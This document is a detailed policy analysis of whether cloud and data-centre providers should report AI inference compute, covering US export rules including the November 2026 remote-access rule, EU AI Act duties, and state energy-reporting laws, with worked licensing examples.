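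The usual defence of a compute threshold, that it is only a filter for choosing a few models whose risk is then assessed more closely, works better for training than for inference. A developer cannot build a leading general-purpose model without heavy training, so a training threshold catches the models that people worry about most, along with some harmless ones. Dangerous use does not require heavy inference in the same way. Heavy inference is a reliable sign that many people, or one very large customer, depend on a service.

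### Small and private deployments

Users can stay out of a provider's records by running models on their own hardware. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a harmless example, a research assistant for independent research groups. Its developers ran it on a machine with two Nvidia RTX 5090s, cards sold mainly to gamers, using models from Alibaba's Qwen family, many of which are open-weight. The machine had no job accounting, so they reported usage in tokens and elapsed time instead of chip-seconds. The web page where people typed their questions ran on a rented server, but the hosting company would have seen only a small, ordinary customer.

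Ansari treats this kind of use as a limit on his findings, because controls that work through a commercial provider are less effective when there isn't one. He expects the problem to grow as developers compress more capability into models that run on consumer hardware.

Running models outside the cloud has limits too. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for handling incidents with released models, argues that most large deployments run in the cloud because big models need a lot of memory and data centres offer the cheapest computation. Two RTX 5090s have 64 gigabytes of memory between them, enough for at most 64 billion parameters at 8 bits each, compared with the trillion in Ord's rough figure. Ord adds that if open-weight models come to depend on heavy inference, their users will have to pay for it, which makes the models less attractive and less dangerous. These limits help with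 uses that need a leading model and a lot of computation, but they do little to stop a patient attacker with a moderately capable model, so it would be misleading to cite that risk as a reason for a reporting duty.

Providers matter more when someone runs an open-weight model on rented machines, because the model's developer cannot switch it off. *Deployment Corrections* suggests that the provider may be the only firm able to identify the deployer and stop the service, and compares the provider to the host of a website that sells illegal drugs. But tracing an incident means searching records after something has gone wrong, so regular reports would not be needed if providers had a duty to keep records and hand them over on request.

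### Models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment means making a model available only within the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper argue that this can be riskier than external deployment. Staff may use versions without the usual refusals, and the models may be able to change the company's code or start training runs. Companies have a strong incentive to use models this way. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Internal use also doesn't generate the complaints, press coverage and outside research that a public product does.

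Kwon and Casper examined the EU's AI Act and code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as they stood in January 2026. They found that the rules are often unclear about whether they cover a developer's internal use of its models. The EU Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, but its definition of putting a system into service includes the developer's own use. The California and New York laws require an assessment before a developer uses a frontier model "extensively internally" but do not define "extensively". The federal bill would forbid non-compliant deployment, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the prohibition would not apply to a model used only internally.

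Even where the rules apply, they are written for products that change in distinct versions. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February with new data and tools. By March it may be much more capable, but no single change was big enough to trigger a disclosure under the company's own criteria. The state laws require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, so regulators would eventually get some information, but not the underlying test results.

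The federal bill would let officials demand code, data and model weights, but the hardest problem is that they would first have to know which company to ask. If a company uses a model only internally, officials would have no reason to ask. New York's registration requirement identifies developers but not the systems they run.

Provider reports would help most in identifying companies that officials don't already know about. Suppose an unfamiliar company rents 20,000 accelerators and never releases anything. Its cloud provider knows that it exists and how much computing it uses, and a report would give officials its name. If providers reported only training runs, the company might appear in one report and never again, even if it went on using the model for years. Reports that also covered inference would show that the accelerators were still in use.

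The provider's billing records would not separate a developer's internal inference from its training. An authority could subtract the compute the developer says it uses to serve customers, but the remainder would still include both training and internal inference. A developer that owns its data centres would be reporting on itself.

Kwon and Casper mention a limit on cumulative inference compute as one possible trigger for obligations. They think such a measure would be harder to game than one based on what a system does, but might not correspond to risk. A limit is particularly attractive for internal use because it could define "extensively" numerically. But it would not cover a model that did a small amount of very consequential work, such as choosing which experiments a laboratory runs.

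Developers can also use inference during training, by having a model reason at length and then teaching a new model to produce the same results directly. Ord argues that if they repeat this process, their best models could improve substantially without anyone outside knowing. He proposes requiring developers to disclose their current capabilities and immediate plans. A compute provider could not supply that information, though it might see the rise in activity.

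### Checking what developers report

The state laws rely on developers' own summaries, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for verifying them. Heim and colleagues' idea of using the compute provider as a verifier is attractive here because the cloud firm, rather than the developer, owns the meters that record compute use.

A fair objection is that the company running a model knows far more about it than the firm that rents out the chips, including which model is running, what it can do, what safeguards are in place and what the staff use it for. A government that wants to understand a deployment will therefore get a better answer from that company. Asking the company may also be simpler, since there are few leading developers.

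A provider can check a developer's claims about quantity, such as how many accelerators it used, where, and since when, but it has almost no information about capability, safeguards or purpose, which are the subjects of developers' risk summaries. Suppose a developer tells California that it has confined a new model to a small internal trial, while its cloud provider reports that the developer's use of one site has tripled. The increase might come from the model or from an unrelated training run, so the mismatch justifies a question that nobody would have known to ask without the provider's report.

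No published study appears to have compared providers' records with developers' filings, so nobody knows how often such a comparison would find anything. Ansari's ratings suggest some caution. He assessed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference and found that the technology needed for fifteen is already in commercial use. But this holds only where the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium capability, and he rated none of the twenty adequate against a deployer with a state's resources.

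### Visibility, early warning or control

Together, the four claims make a reasonable case for visibility. A government that received regular reports from providers would know the largest users of AI compute, including companies that sell nothing to the public, and roughly where the capacity is and how quickly each user is growing. Much of this value would come from reporting all heavy users, whatever they run. Including inference would also let the government keep track of a company after its training run ends and see how dependent the country's businesses have become on particular providers, which training reports could not show.

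Early warning is harder. A sudden increase in usage by an unknown customer could justify a telephone call, and *Deployment Corrections* proposes extra checks on, for example, new customers who rent more than 1,000 chips for three months. These steps would give officials time to ask questions about a slow build-up, but they would not help with the network attack, which might be over in hours or days, well before a monthly report arrived. For emergencies, the paper also suggests a direct line between law enforcement and providers, but an urgent call depends on someone noticing harm, not on volume.

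The arguments for reporting large-scale inference give little support for controlling it. *Deployment Corrections* raises the possibility of requiring users to register or license models for large-scale inference, but acknowledges that this might be hard to verify and enforce. Providers can often shut down a service if their contracts and technical permissions allow it. But an authority would need evidence about the model or its use to justify ordering a shutdown, and volume alone is not enough. A rule that restricted services because of their size would affect the chatbot but not the attackers.

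## What existing rules make compute providers report

The United States came closest to making compute providers report inference with President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required reports on large clusters and is no longer in force. Data centres today report mostly on electricity and water. BIS's November 2026 export rule requires monthly reports on foreign access to chips, not on inference in general.

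| Measure | Who reports to whom | Status in late 2026 | Treatment of inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (US, 2021) | Nobody yet; the Commerce Department was to write rules for cloud firms | In force, without a final rule | Foreign customers identified whatever they run |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters (US, 2023) | Cluster owners to Commerce | Revoked | Covered if the cluster was big enough |
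| Executive Order 14110, foreign customers (US, 2023) | Cloud firms to Commerce | Revoked | Not covered |
| Proposed rule of January 2024 (US) | Cloud firms to Commerce | Not finalised | Customers identified, but only training reported |
| Proposed rule of September 2024 (US) | Cluster owners and developers to BIS | Not finalised | Covered if the cluster was big enough |
| AI Act (EU) | Model developers to the European Commission | In force | Number of users can count; no duty on compute providers |
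| Energy Efficiency Directive (EU) | Data centres from 500 kilowatts to an EU database | In force | Included in the energy total |
| AB 1577 (California) | Data centres to the state energy commission | Signed, generally effective January 2027 | Included in the energy total |
| H.R. 9183 (US) | AI data centres above 50 megawatts to the Environmental Protection Agency | Bill in Congress | Named in the definition of a facility |

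### Identifying foreign customers

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 in January 2021 to make it harder for foreign hackers to rent American servers anonymously. It relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations for US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), but put no duty on them directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained this in the proposal it published three years later.

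The text of that proposal is in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws kept at Georgetown University. A provider would first have to establish whether the customer, and anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it, was American. If they all were, the rules would not apply to that account. A foreign customer would have to give its name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and the provider would log the internet addresses used to reach the account. The provider would have to verify the customer's identity before opening the account and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

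This part of the proposal mainly requires KYC and record keeping, so most of this information would stay with the provider. Commerce would receive a yearly certification covering how the provider checked identities, how many customers it had, which foreign resellers it supplied and how many foreign accounts it had not yet verified.

If a Brazilian company rented 5,000 accelerators from an American cloud provider to run a chatbot, the provider would know who owns the company and where it logs in from. The Commerce Department would see only a customer total that included the company, and would learn its name only if the department or an investigator asked. If an American company did the same, the provider would not need to keep any of these records once it had confirmed that the owners were American.

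### Reporting foreign customers' training runs

In October 2023, Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud firms to report whenever a foreign person used their services to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity (Federal Register, 2023). Until Commerce set its own criteria, a model met this description if it needed more than 10²⁶ operations and was trained on a very large cluster in a single data centre. Read strictly, the second condition would have let a foreign customer avoid a report by splitting its training run between distant sites.

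BIS put this duty into the same January 2024 proposal as the identity checks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* points out that the proposal therefore carried out two separate orders. A provider would have 15 days to report after a covered transaction, or after learning of one. The report would name the customer and its ultimate owner, give the training run's estimated number of operations and expected start and end dates, and identify the main type of accelerator. It would also describe how the customer protected the finished model from theft and list any relevant security breaches in the previous four years. Foreign resellers would report to the American provider, which would forward the reports to Commerce.

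According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, a provider would have "knowledge" of a training run if it was aware of a high probability of one, and an authority could infer that awareness if the provider deliberately avoided finding out. The maximum civil penalty would be the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. On a $500 million lease, that would be $1 billion. BIS could exempt a provider with a good abuse-prevention programme from the identity checks, but not from the training reports.

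None of this would cover inference. The proposal defines training as any process by which a model learns from data, and a finished model does not learn when it answers customers' questions. In one of BIS's worked examples, an American firm invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in credits for its own cloud. The firm must report the deal if it has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train a large enough model, but not if the developer uses them to serve a finished model, even to ten million people.

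The duty covers transactions that "could result" in training, which more naturally means planned training whose final size is uncertain. Another of the examples is a model that starts below the threshold and grows past it after training begins. The required report must also include the size and dates of a training run, which a provider whose customer only ran inference would not have. A cautious lawyer might still worry about inference, because a cluster large enough to serve a leading model to millions of people could probably train one too.

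The proposal was also incomplete on training, because it left the compute threshold for a "large" model to later rules. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown research centre, urged BIS to set that threshold. Like Egan and Heim, CSET also wanted the United States to align its requirements with those of its allies.

### Reporting large clusters

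Executive Order 14110 contained another reporting duty, which applied to American companies regardless of who their customers were. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster would have to report its existence, location and total computing power. The duty relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defence.

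The order set an initial threshold until Commerce defined its own. It covered any cluster that was housed in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second "for training AI". That is about 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the number format used.

The phrase "for training AI" describes a cluster's capacity, so the order also covered clusters used for inference. A cluster has the same theoretical capacity whether its owner is training a model, serving one to the public or leaving the machines idle. The order had no exemption for clusters that only ran finished models. A cloud firm using 100,000 suitably connected H100s to run a chatbot would have had to report them.

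The rule was aimed at training, so its coverage of inference was a side effect and had limits. The owner of a cluster of chips that run models well but are poorly suited to training them could have argued that it had little capacity "for training AI". A provider could also have built its inference sites with slower links between machines, since separate requests don't need to exchange data. With 2024 chips, most of the 10 to 30 megawatt inference deployments that Bashir and colleagues describe would have been too small to count.

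BIS turned the cluster duty into a draft regulation in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The draft dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre and raised the network speed threshold to more than 300 gigabits per second. It counted machines that were "transitively connected", so if machine A had a fast link to B, and B had one to C, all three belonged to the same cluster. Several buildings on one campus could then count together, which would have brought in more inference capacity than the original definition. It is less clear whether data centres in different cities would count as one cluster if they had fast enough links.

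Companies would report every quarter on clusters and on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including any planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which companies would have 30 days to answer. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all new respondents would spend about 5,000 hours a year in total on the reports. It expected more companies to be covered as the technology advanced, but said that updating the thresholds might limit the increase.

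In its press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security presented the draft rule as a duty on leading developers and cloud providers. However, a cloud provider would have to report only on its own clusters and any large training runs it conducted itself. If a developer rented a cluster to train a model, the developer would report the training run and the cloud provider would report the cluster. Neither would have to report how much of the cluster's time went to inference.

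The questions BIS planned to send would not have filled that gap. The draft covers training activities, ownership of the model's parameters, safety testing, and anything else that bears on safety or national security. The law firm WSGR also expected questions about cluster ownership and hardware capacity, but it described that capacity as hardware "for model development". The draft's last topic was broad enough that BIS could have asked about inference, and perhaps eventually would have.

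Another problem is that the draft regulation ties reporting to obtaining or building a cluster, while inference continues for years afterwards. Biden's order covered anyone who "possessed" a cluster, but the draft regulation covers "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. Suppose a cloud firm took delivery of a large cluster in February 2025 and then built nothing else. It would have to report the cluster by 15 April 2025 and then confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had no new activity to report. After January 2027 it could stop filing. If the cluster served users until 2030, the government would receive no further reports on it for about three years.

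The draft definition of training indirectly includes some inference. It covers fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the scores they receive. Much of the computation goes into producing the answers, which is technically inference. But a developer would probably have had to count it towards the 10²⁶ operations because it is part of how the model learns.

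### What remained after the revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told agencies to review what they had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his policy. This affected the American measures unevenly because they had different legal foundations.

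Executive Order 13984 is still in effect, so the identity checks in the January 2024 proposal still have an order behind them, although the training reports no longer do. The proposal was still listed as not enacted when AGORA collected its copy in March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. Commerce could in principle finalize the identity checks alone. American cloud firms would then have to identify their foreign inference customers but not report what those customers ran.

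The September 2024 proposal was in a weaker position because both its cluster duty and its developer duty came from the revoked order. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists it as still unfinished in November 2024, and BIS does not appear to have finalised it since.

However, the government had already used the cluster reporting requirement once. In January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the most powerful models. According to WSGR, both major developers and compute providers responded. The Defense Production Act generally forbids BIS from publishing the answers, so the public doesn't know what companies reported about the use of clusters.

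BIS sent that survey under powers that predate Biden's order. It could therefore send another without a new AI law, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act's information-gathering powers. A question about inference would suit the Act's purpose fairly well. In its September 2024 proposal, BIS argued that the defence industry must be able to use the most capable models, and running those models for the armed forces takes inference capacity. But the survey would collect information only once, and a regular reporting duty would still need a regulation.

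### European rules

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on "providers", meaning companies that develop a model, or have it developed, and put it on the market under their own name. A cloud firm does not become a provider in this sense just by hosting another company's model. Google, for instance, owes these duties for Gemini but not for Claude, which it resells.

When a model reaches the 10²⁵ threshold, its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Developers must also keep technical documentation that includes the amount of computation used in training, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents. None of these rules requires developers to report the computation used for inference.

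The EU AI Act does take some account of the scale of use, but it counts users rather than computing operations. The Commission can designate a model below the training threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria set out in an annex to the Act. These include the number of registered end users and the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there.

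The Commission would normally have to get those numbers from the developer. This works for a model that the developer serves itself, but not for an open-weight model whose business users have accounts with other companies. The Act does not require those companies to report the totals regularly. A small reporting duty on them would help the Commission apply a criterion it already has.

The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires providers of cloud and data-centre services to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant security incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This shows that urgent reporting by compute providers is feasible, although a breach is a much clearer event to report than a rise in inference.

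The Energy Efficiency Directive sets the main regular reporting requirement for European data centres. Those with at least 500 kilowatts of installed power demand for computing equipment must report to an EU database every year, unless they serve only defence and civil protection. They report energy and water use, reused heat, renewable energy, server and storage capacity, and data traffic. The Commission publishes the results only as national and EU-wide totals.

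The directive's 500-kilowatt threshold is low enough to cover a typical 10-megawatt inference deployment, which is 20 times larger. But the directive covers data centres of every kind, so a bank's payment servers fall under the same reporting duty as accelerators running a chatbot. The traffic figures do little to distinguish the two. At roughly four bytes per token, a service that processes a trillion tokens of text a month moves only about 4 terabytes, or little more than a thousand hours of high-definition video. A small streaming service could therefore have far more traffic than a very large text-based AI service.

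The main cloud measure on the Commission's 2026 agenda was the Cloud and AI Development Act. Its announced aims were to expand Europe's data-centre capacity and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. They did not include requiring providers to report inference.

### Reports about buildings

State frontier-AI laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, bind developers rather than compute providers. State duties on data centre owners and operators concern resource use.

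In September 2026, California's governor signed AB 1577, which requires qualifying data centres to report to the California Energy Commission. The National Law Review (2026) lists the required information, including the facility's size and electrical capacity, its energy and water use, on-site generation, fuel and renewable sources, and whether it takes part in programmes that pay or ask large users to cut demand when the grid is under strain. The list does not include the number or type of chips, the customers or the kind of work. The state intends to use the reports to forecast electricity demand, and for that purpose it makes little difference what the chips compute.

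Participation in those programmes could give a weak hint about the kind of work a site does. A training run or a batch of documents can pause for an hour, but a live chatbot cannot easily do so, so a site that regularly cuts its demand is less likely to be serving live users. However, a cloud firm could also cut a site's demand by sending users' requests to another region, so the hint would often be misleading.

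H.R. 9183, the federal bill on AI data centres above 50 megawatts, explicitly mentions inference. It would require operators to report yearly to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to Broadband Breakfast, the EPA would first ask an operator that had not reported to correct the failure. If the report was still missing six months after its due date, the agency could impose a penalty based on the facility's size and the length of the delay. The bill doesn't set an amount. An earlier bill, from 2024, would have created only a voluntary reporting system.

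The bill uses inference to define which buildings report, but it would not necessarily produce a figure for inference, because operators would report environmental impacts, such as energy, water and pollution, for the whole facility. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would convene a group to develop measurement standards, which could conceivably include a way to divide energy between training and inference. But dividing it would require information from whoever runs the chips, and in a rented building that is the tenant, not the building's operator.

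The 50-megawatt threshold would also leave out some sizeable sites. A data centre under construction in Vernon, near Los Angeles, has 49.5 megawatts of secured power (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Barragán Wants the EPA to Publish Annual Data*). The bill adds together facilities on the same or connected sites, so operators could not avoid the duty by dividing one site into several buildings, but smaller sites in different towns would count separately.

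The bill is far from becoming law. It has been before two House committees since June 2026, and Senator Ed Markey has introduced a version in the Senate. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will expire and supporters would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control the House, which improves its chances there. However, Broadband Breakfast suggests they could settle on a threshold of 100 megawatts, the figure used in a separate bill on electricity costs. That threshold would exclude even more of the sites that run inference.

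Energy reports give some information about inference because they put a rough limit on how much computation a site can perform. Suppose a data centre reports that it used 350 gigawatt-hours in a year with a power usage effectiveness (the building's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment) of 1.25. Its computing equipment then used 280 gigawatt-hours. A standard Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so 280 gigawatt-hours could run about 25,000 H100s at full power all year.

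If the site used newer chips, the same energy would allow much more computation, and the California report does not cover which chips are installed. Some of the energy would go to storage and ordinary servers. An authority could conclude that the site is too small to serve a very popular model alone, or large enough to be worth asking about, but it could not work out how many tokens the site produced.

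Annual totals also do not show the daily rise and fall in power use that could best distinguish live inference from training. Hourly readings might show it, at least at a site with a single large tenant. The electricity company has detailed readings, but these laws do not require it to share them with an AI regulator.

Malaysia's plan combines disclosure of chip imports with disclosure of power use, which together would give a better estimate of a site's computing than either could alone. Import records could show which chips had arrived and how many, while power use would suggest how heavily the owners were running them. If a data centre imported 20,000 accelerators but drew enough power for only 5,000, officials would have good reason to ask where the rest were. Officials could not tell from these records whether the accelerators in use were training a model or serving one, or for whom.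 Since July 2025, Malaysia has also required a permit for exporting high-performance American AI chips or moving them through the country.

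## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

The remote-access rule depends almost entirely on who the customer is, which disclosures about buildings and chip imports leave out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Under it, a firm may need a US licence to supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other listed countries, even if the chips stay in a third country. The rule mainly requires licences and customer checks, and its reporting duties are narrow. It matters for inference because it pushes cloud firms outside the United States to find out who ultimately uses their machines.

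### Renting chips that a company cannot buy

In October 2023, BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The restriction did not expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but appeared free to rent them elsewhere, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers, mostly to sell computing power into China and probably also to divert some chips there.

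In January 2025, the Biden administration tried a broader approach with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule revised the controls on advanced chips, added a control on the unpublished parameters of certain advanced models, and sorted countries into three tiers. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), the first tier would have been exempt from licensing, the second would have had a presumption of approval, and the third, which included China, a presumption of denial.

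The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The remote-access rule formally removes most of it, including the control on model parameters (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). That control would have given the US government some control over where companies could host leading closed models abroad. The government now relies on controlling the chips and, since November 2026, who uses them remotely.

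### When a firm needs a licence

Under the new section 744.24 of the US export regulations, a transaction needs a licence if it meets four conditions:

1. The items are controlled AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, servers that contain them, or related software and technology.
2. Somebody exports the items, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country.
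3. The items are for a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, that provides or will provide access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for companies from the listed countries. A company counts if it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo.
4. The person making the transaction has "knowledge" of that use.

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP values of the chips concerned. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The article also gives the number of embargoed countries as 22, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

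The second condition can apply even when no chip moves, because BIS treats a change to a prohibited use as a transfer. For example, a cloud firm in Norway that lawfully bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 for Norwegian customers would now need a licence to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that the requirement applies to whoever holds the equipment, including a firm that had no part in the original export.

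The Norwegian firm also can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a server made in Europe. US export law often exempts foreign products with small amounts of American content, but suppliers cannot use that exemption when they know the end use is prohibited, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Data centres in the United States seem to be outside the rule, because it applies to exports and transfers abroad. A Chinese company that rented chips in Virginia would not trigger it. The identity checks proposed in January 2024, which were not finalised, would have covered that customer.

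BIS will review licence applications case by case. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS can also tell a particular firm that it needs a licence if BIS considers the risk of prohibited use unacceptable.

### Why the rule covers inference

The official summary emphasises BIS's aim of stopping companies from countries of concern from using American chips to train advanced models. But the licence conditions do not mention the kind of work, and 750 H100s have the same TPP whether they are training a model or answering shoppers' questions. In its explanation of the rule, BIS also refers to computing power that companies could use for the "training or running" of advanced models.

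The preamble, the explanatory text before the regulation, is more specific about intermediaries. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's summary, the restriction covers a data centre whose customer is not from a listed country but trains models for a company from one, takes part in training them, or merely provides models to that company. A firm that provides a model is selling inference, so a managed model service in Singapore that rents its chips can create a licensing problem for their owner by serving a company from a listed country.

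The rule also excludes commercial recommender systems, the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show each person. This exclusion would be largely unnecessary if the rule covered only the training of advanced models, because recommender systems use inference to rank products for shoppers, although retailers also retrain them.

Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that the exclusion does not cover systems that generate new content or incorporate a model that can. A Chinese retailer could therefore use rented chips to rank handbags, but might lose the exclusion if the same system also wrote the product descriptions. The article says a tool must be used exclusively for recommendations, while Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes qualifying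 systems as ones used "primarily" to filter and suggest. The difference matters because retailers increasingly combine recommendation with search and chat.

### What an operator has to find out

A data centre operator that rents out controlled chips now needs to know who ultimately owns its customers. A billing address in Singapore isn't enough, because a Singaporean company with a parent in Shenzhen counts as Chinese. BIS also expects operators to check for direct and indirect ownership or control by people from the listed countries. This goes further than the headquarters test, so an operator would still have reason to ask about a Chinese investor's stake that might not trigger a licence requirement.

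The operator may also need to know who its customers' customers are, but its existing contracts may not give it the right to ask. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer suggests that operators may have to amend these contracts, and that their customers may have to amend their own terms of service. The information would then pass up the chain to the operator.

Finally, the operator has to add up capacity across linked data centres, which the rule defines as facilities whose physical or digital connections let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. This describes many large inference services. Two sites serving the same chatbot would probably be counted together, while two training clusters in different cities might well count separately. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the computing for customers from the listed countries separate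 from the computing for other customers. This would make the total easier to calculate, but would lose some of the flexibility that makes shared inference cheap.

Most of this information would stay with the companies. BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre screens its customers. An exporter that ships without a licence must also tell the recipient that switching to the restricted use later would require authorisation.

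The rule gives data centres a strong reason to cooperate with suppliers. Before shipping, a supplier must obtain "sufficient information" about a data centre's customer checks. If the data centre cannot or will not provide it, the supplier has what export lawyers call a red flag, a warning sign that a firm must resolve. Under this rule, an unresolved red flag creates a presumption that the supplier knows about a prohibited use. That meets the fourth condition for a licence, even if nobody has shown that the data centre has any Chinese customers.

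A foreign cloud firm needs more chips every year or two, and its supplier now has to ask it questions on BIS's behalf. This gives the United States leverage that an ordinary reporting duty on foreign providers would not give it. That leverage depends on the supplier asking seriously and the cloud firm answering truthfully.

### A model service with a Chinese customer

Suppose a Japanese cloud firm runs an open-weight model on 4,000 H100s, half in Tokyo and half in Osaka, and sends each request to whichever site is less busy. One customer is an Osaka retailer whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. The retailer uses the model for a shopping assistant, and its requests take up about 5% of the service's capacity.

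The retailer counts as a Chinese company because of its parent. The recommender exclusion doesn't apply because the assistant writes new text. The two sites are linked, so the firm has to count all 4,000 chips together, for a total of about 64 million TPP.

It is much harder to say how much of that computing power the retailer has access to. Its requests can go to any of the 4,000 chips, whose combined TPP is far above the threshold, but it uses only a twentieth of their capacity, or 3.2 million TPP, which is far below it. The definition of aggregate TPP adds up whole chips, which supports counting all 4,000. But a Chinese company that sent the service a single prompt a day would then trigger a licence requirement, which would be an odd result for a rule about significant volumes of computing. Counting only the capacity each customer uses is more sensible, but the firm would have to measure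 each customer's share of its chips and decide whether to use the average, the busiest hour or something else.

If the retailer reserves 1,000 of the chips for a holiday sale, they total about 16 million TPP. Under both readings, the cloud firm needs a licence before it makes the change, because the new use counts as a transfer of chips it already owns.

The retailer could instead buy its assistant from a software company in Seoul that rents 1,000 chips from the cloud firm and serves 300 shops. The Korean company isn't from a listed country, but it provides a model to the retailer, which is. If the cloud firm knows this, it faces the same question about shares, but only the Korean company has the figures needed to answer it.

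If the cloud firm then orders 2,000 more chips but refuses to tell its supplier how it screens customers, perhaps because it promised those customers confidentiality, the supplier has a red flag and will probably not ship without a licence. The cloud firm could avoid this by dropping the retailer. BIS would then receive no application or report and would learn nothing more about the service.

### The reports

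The monthly reports come from a separate part of the rule, which requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion too high. Recipients headquartered in the US, and foreign companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, are excluded from the licence requirement if the monthly reports are filed. Amazon, for example, could then equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence.

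The law firms disagree about who must file the reports. Morrison Foerster assigns the duty to the exporter, re-exporter or transferor. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) assigns it to the US-headquartered recipient. The first reading fits the regulations better, because the sender would otherwise need the licence. The difference matters when a server maker sells to a cloud firm, but not when a cloud firm ships its own servers to its own building.

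The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes the filing instructions on its website and warns that they may change, so the required contents of the reports are less settled than the threshold. The exclusion depends on where the recipient is headquartered, not on what the chips run. The reports would therefore have to show who received the chips, and there is no obvious reason for them to cover inference, customers or tokens.

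Under a second reporting requirement, firms that rely on the exclusion for recommender systems must tell BIS, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney. This is the closest the rule comes to requiring a report about inference, and it concerns the type of inference that BIS regards as harmless.

| Duty | Who bears it | What BIS receives | Information about inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for serving companies from listed countries above 12 million TPP | The supplier, or the firm that holds the chips | An application | Probably the customer and the capacity involved |
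| Customer checks | Suppliers and data centres | Nothing routinely | Ownership and intermediaries, kept in company records |
| Monthly reports for the five countries | The sender, on Morrison Foerster's reading | Regular reports | None that the exclusion requires |
| Report on the recommender exclusion | Presumably the firm relying on it | Notice that it uses the exclusion | That the work is recommendation |

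### What remains in dispute

Firms that already serve companies from the listed countries have the most urgent problem. A data centre that provided them with a "significant volume" of computing power before the rule's publication must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions. Filing an application by then is not enough, so a firm that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the provision does not define "significant volume". It most naturally means the same 12 million TPP, and Morrison Foerster describes the control in those terms. A cautious operator whose Chinese customer rents 500 H100s might still want written confirmation of that reading.

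It is also unclear whether separate customers count together. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre, each has about 1.6 million TPP, and together they have about 16 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to "companies" in its summary and "an entity" in its more detailed explanation, so the wording supports either answer. Counting customers together would make it harder to hide one large user behind several small ones, but an eighth small customer could then push the total over the limit and leave the other seven needing a licence.

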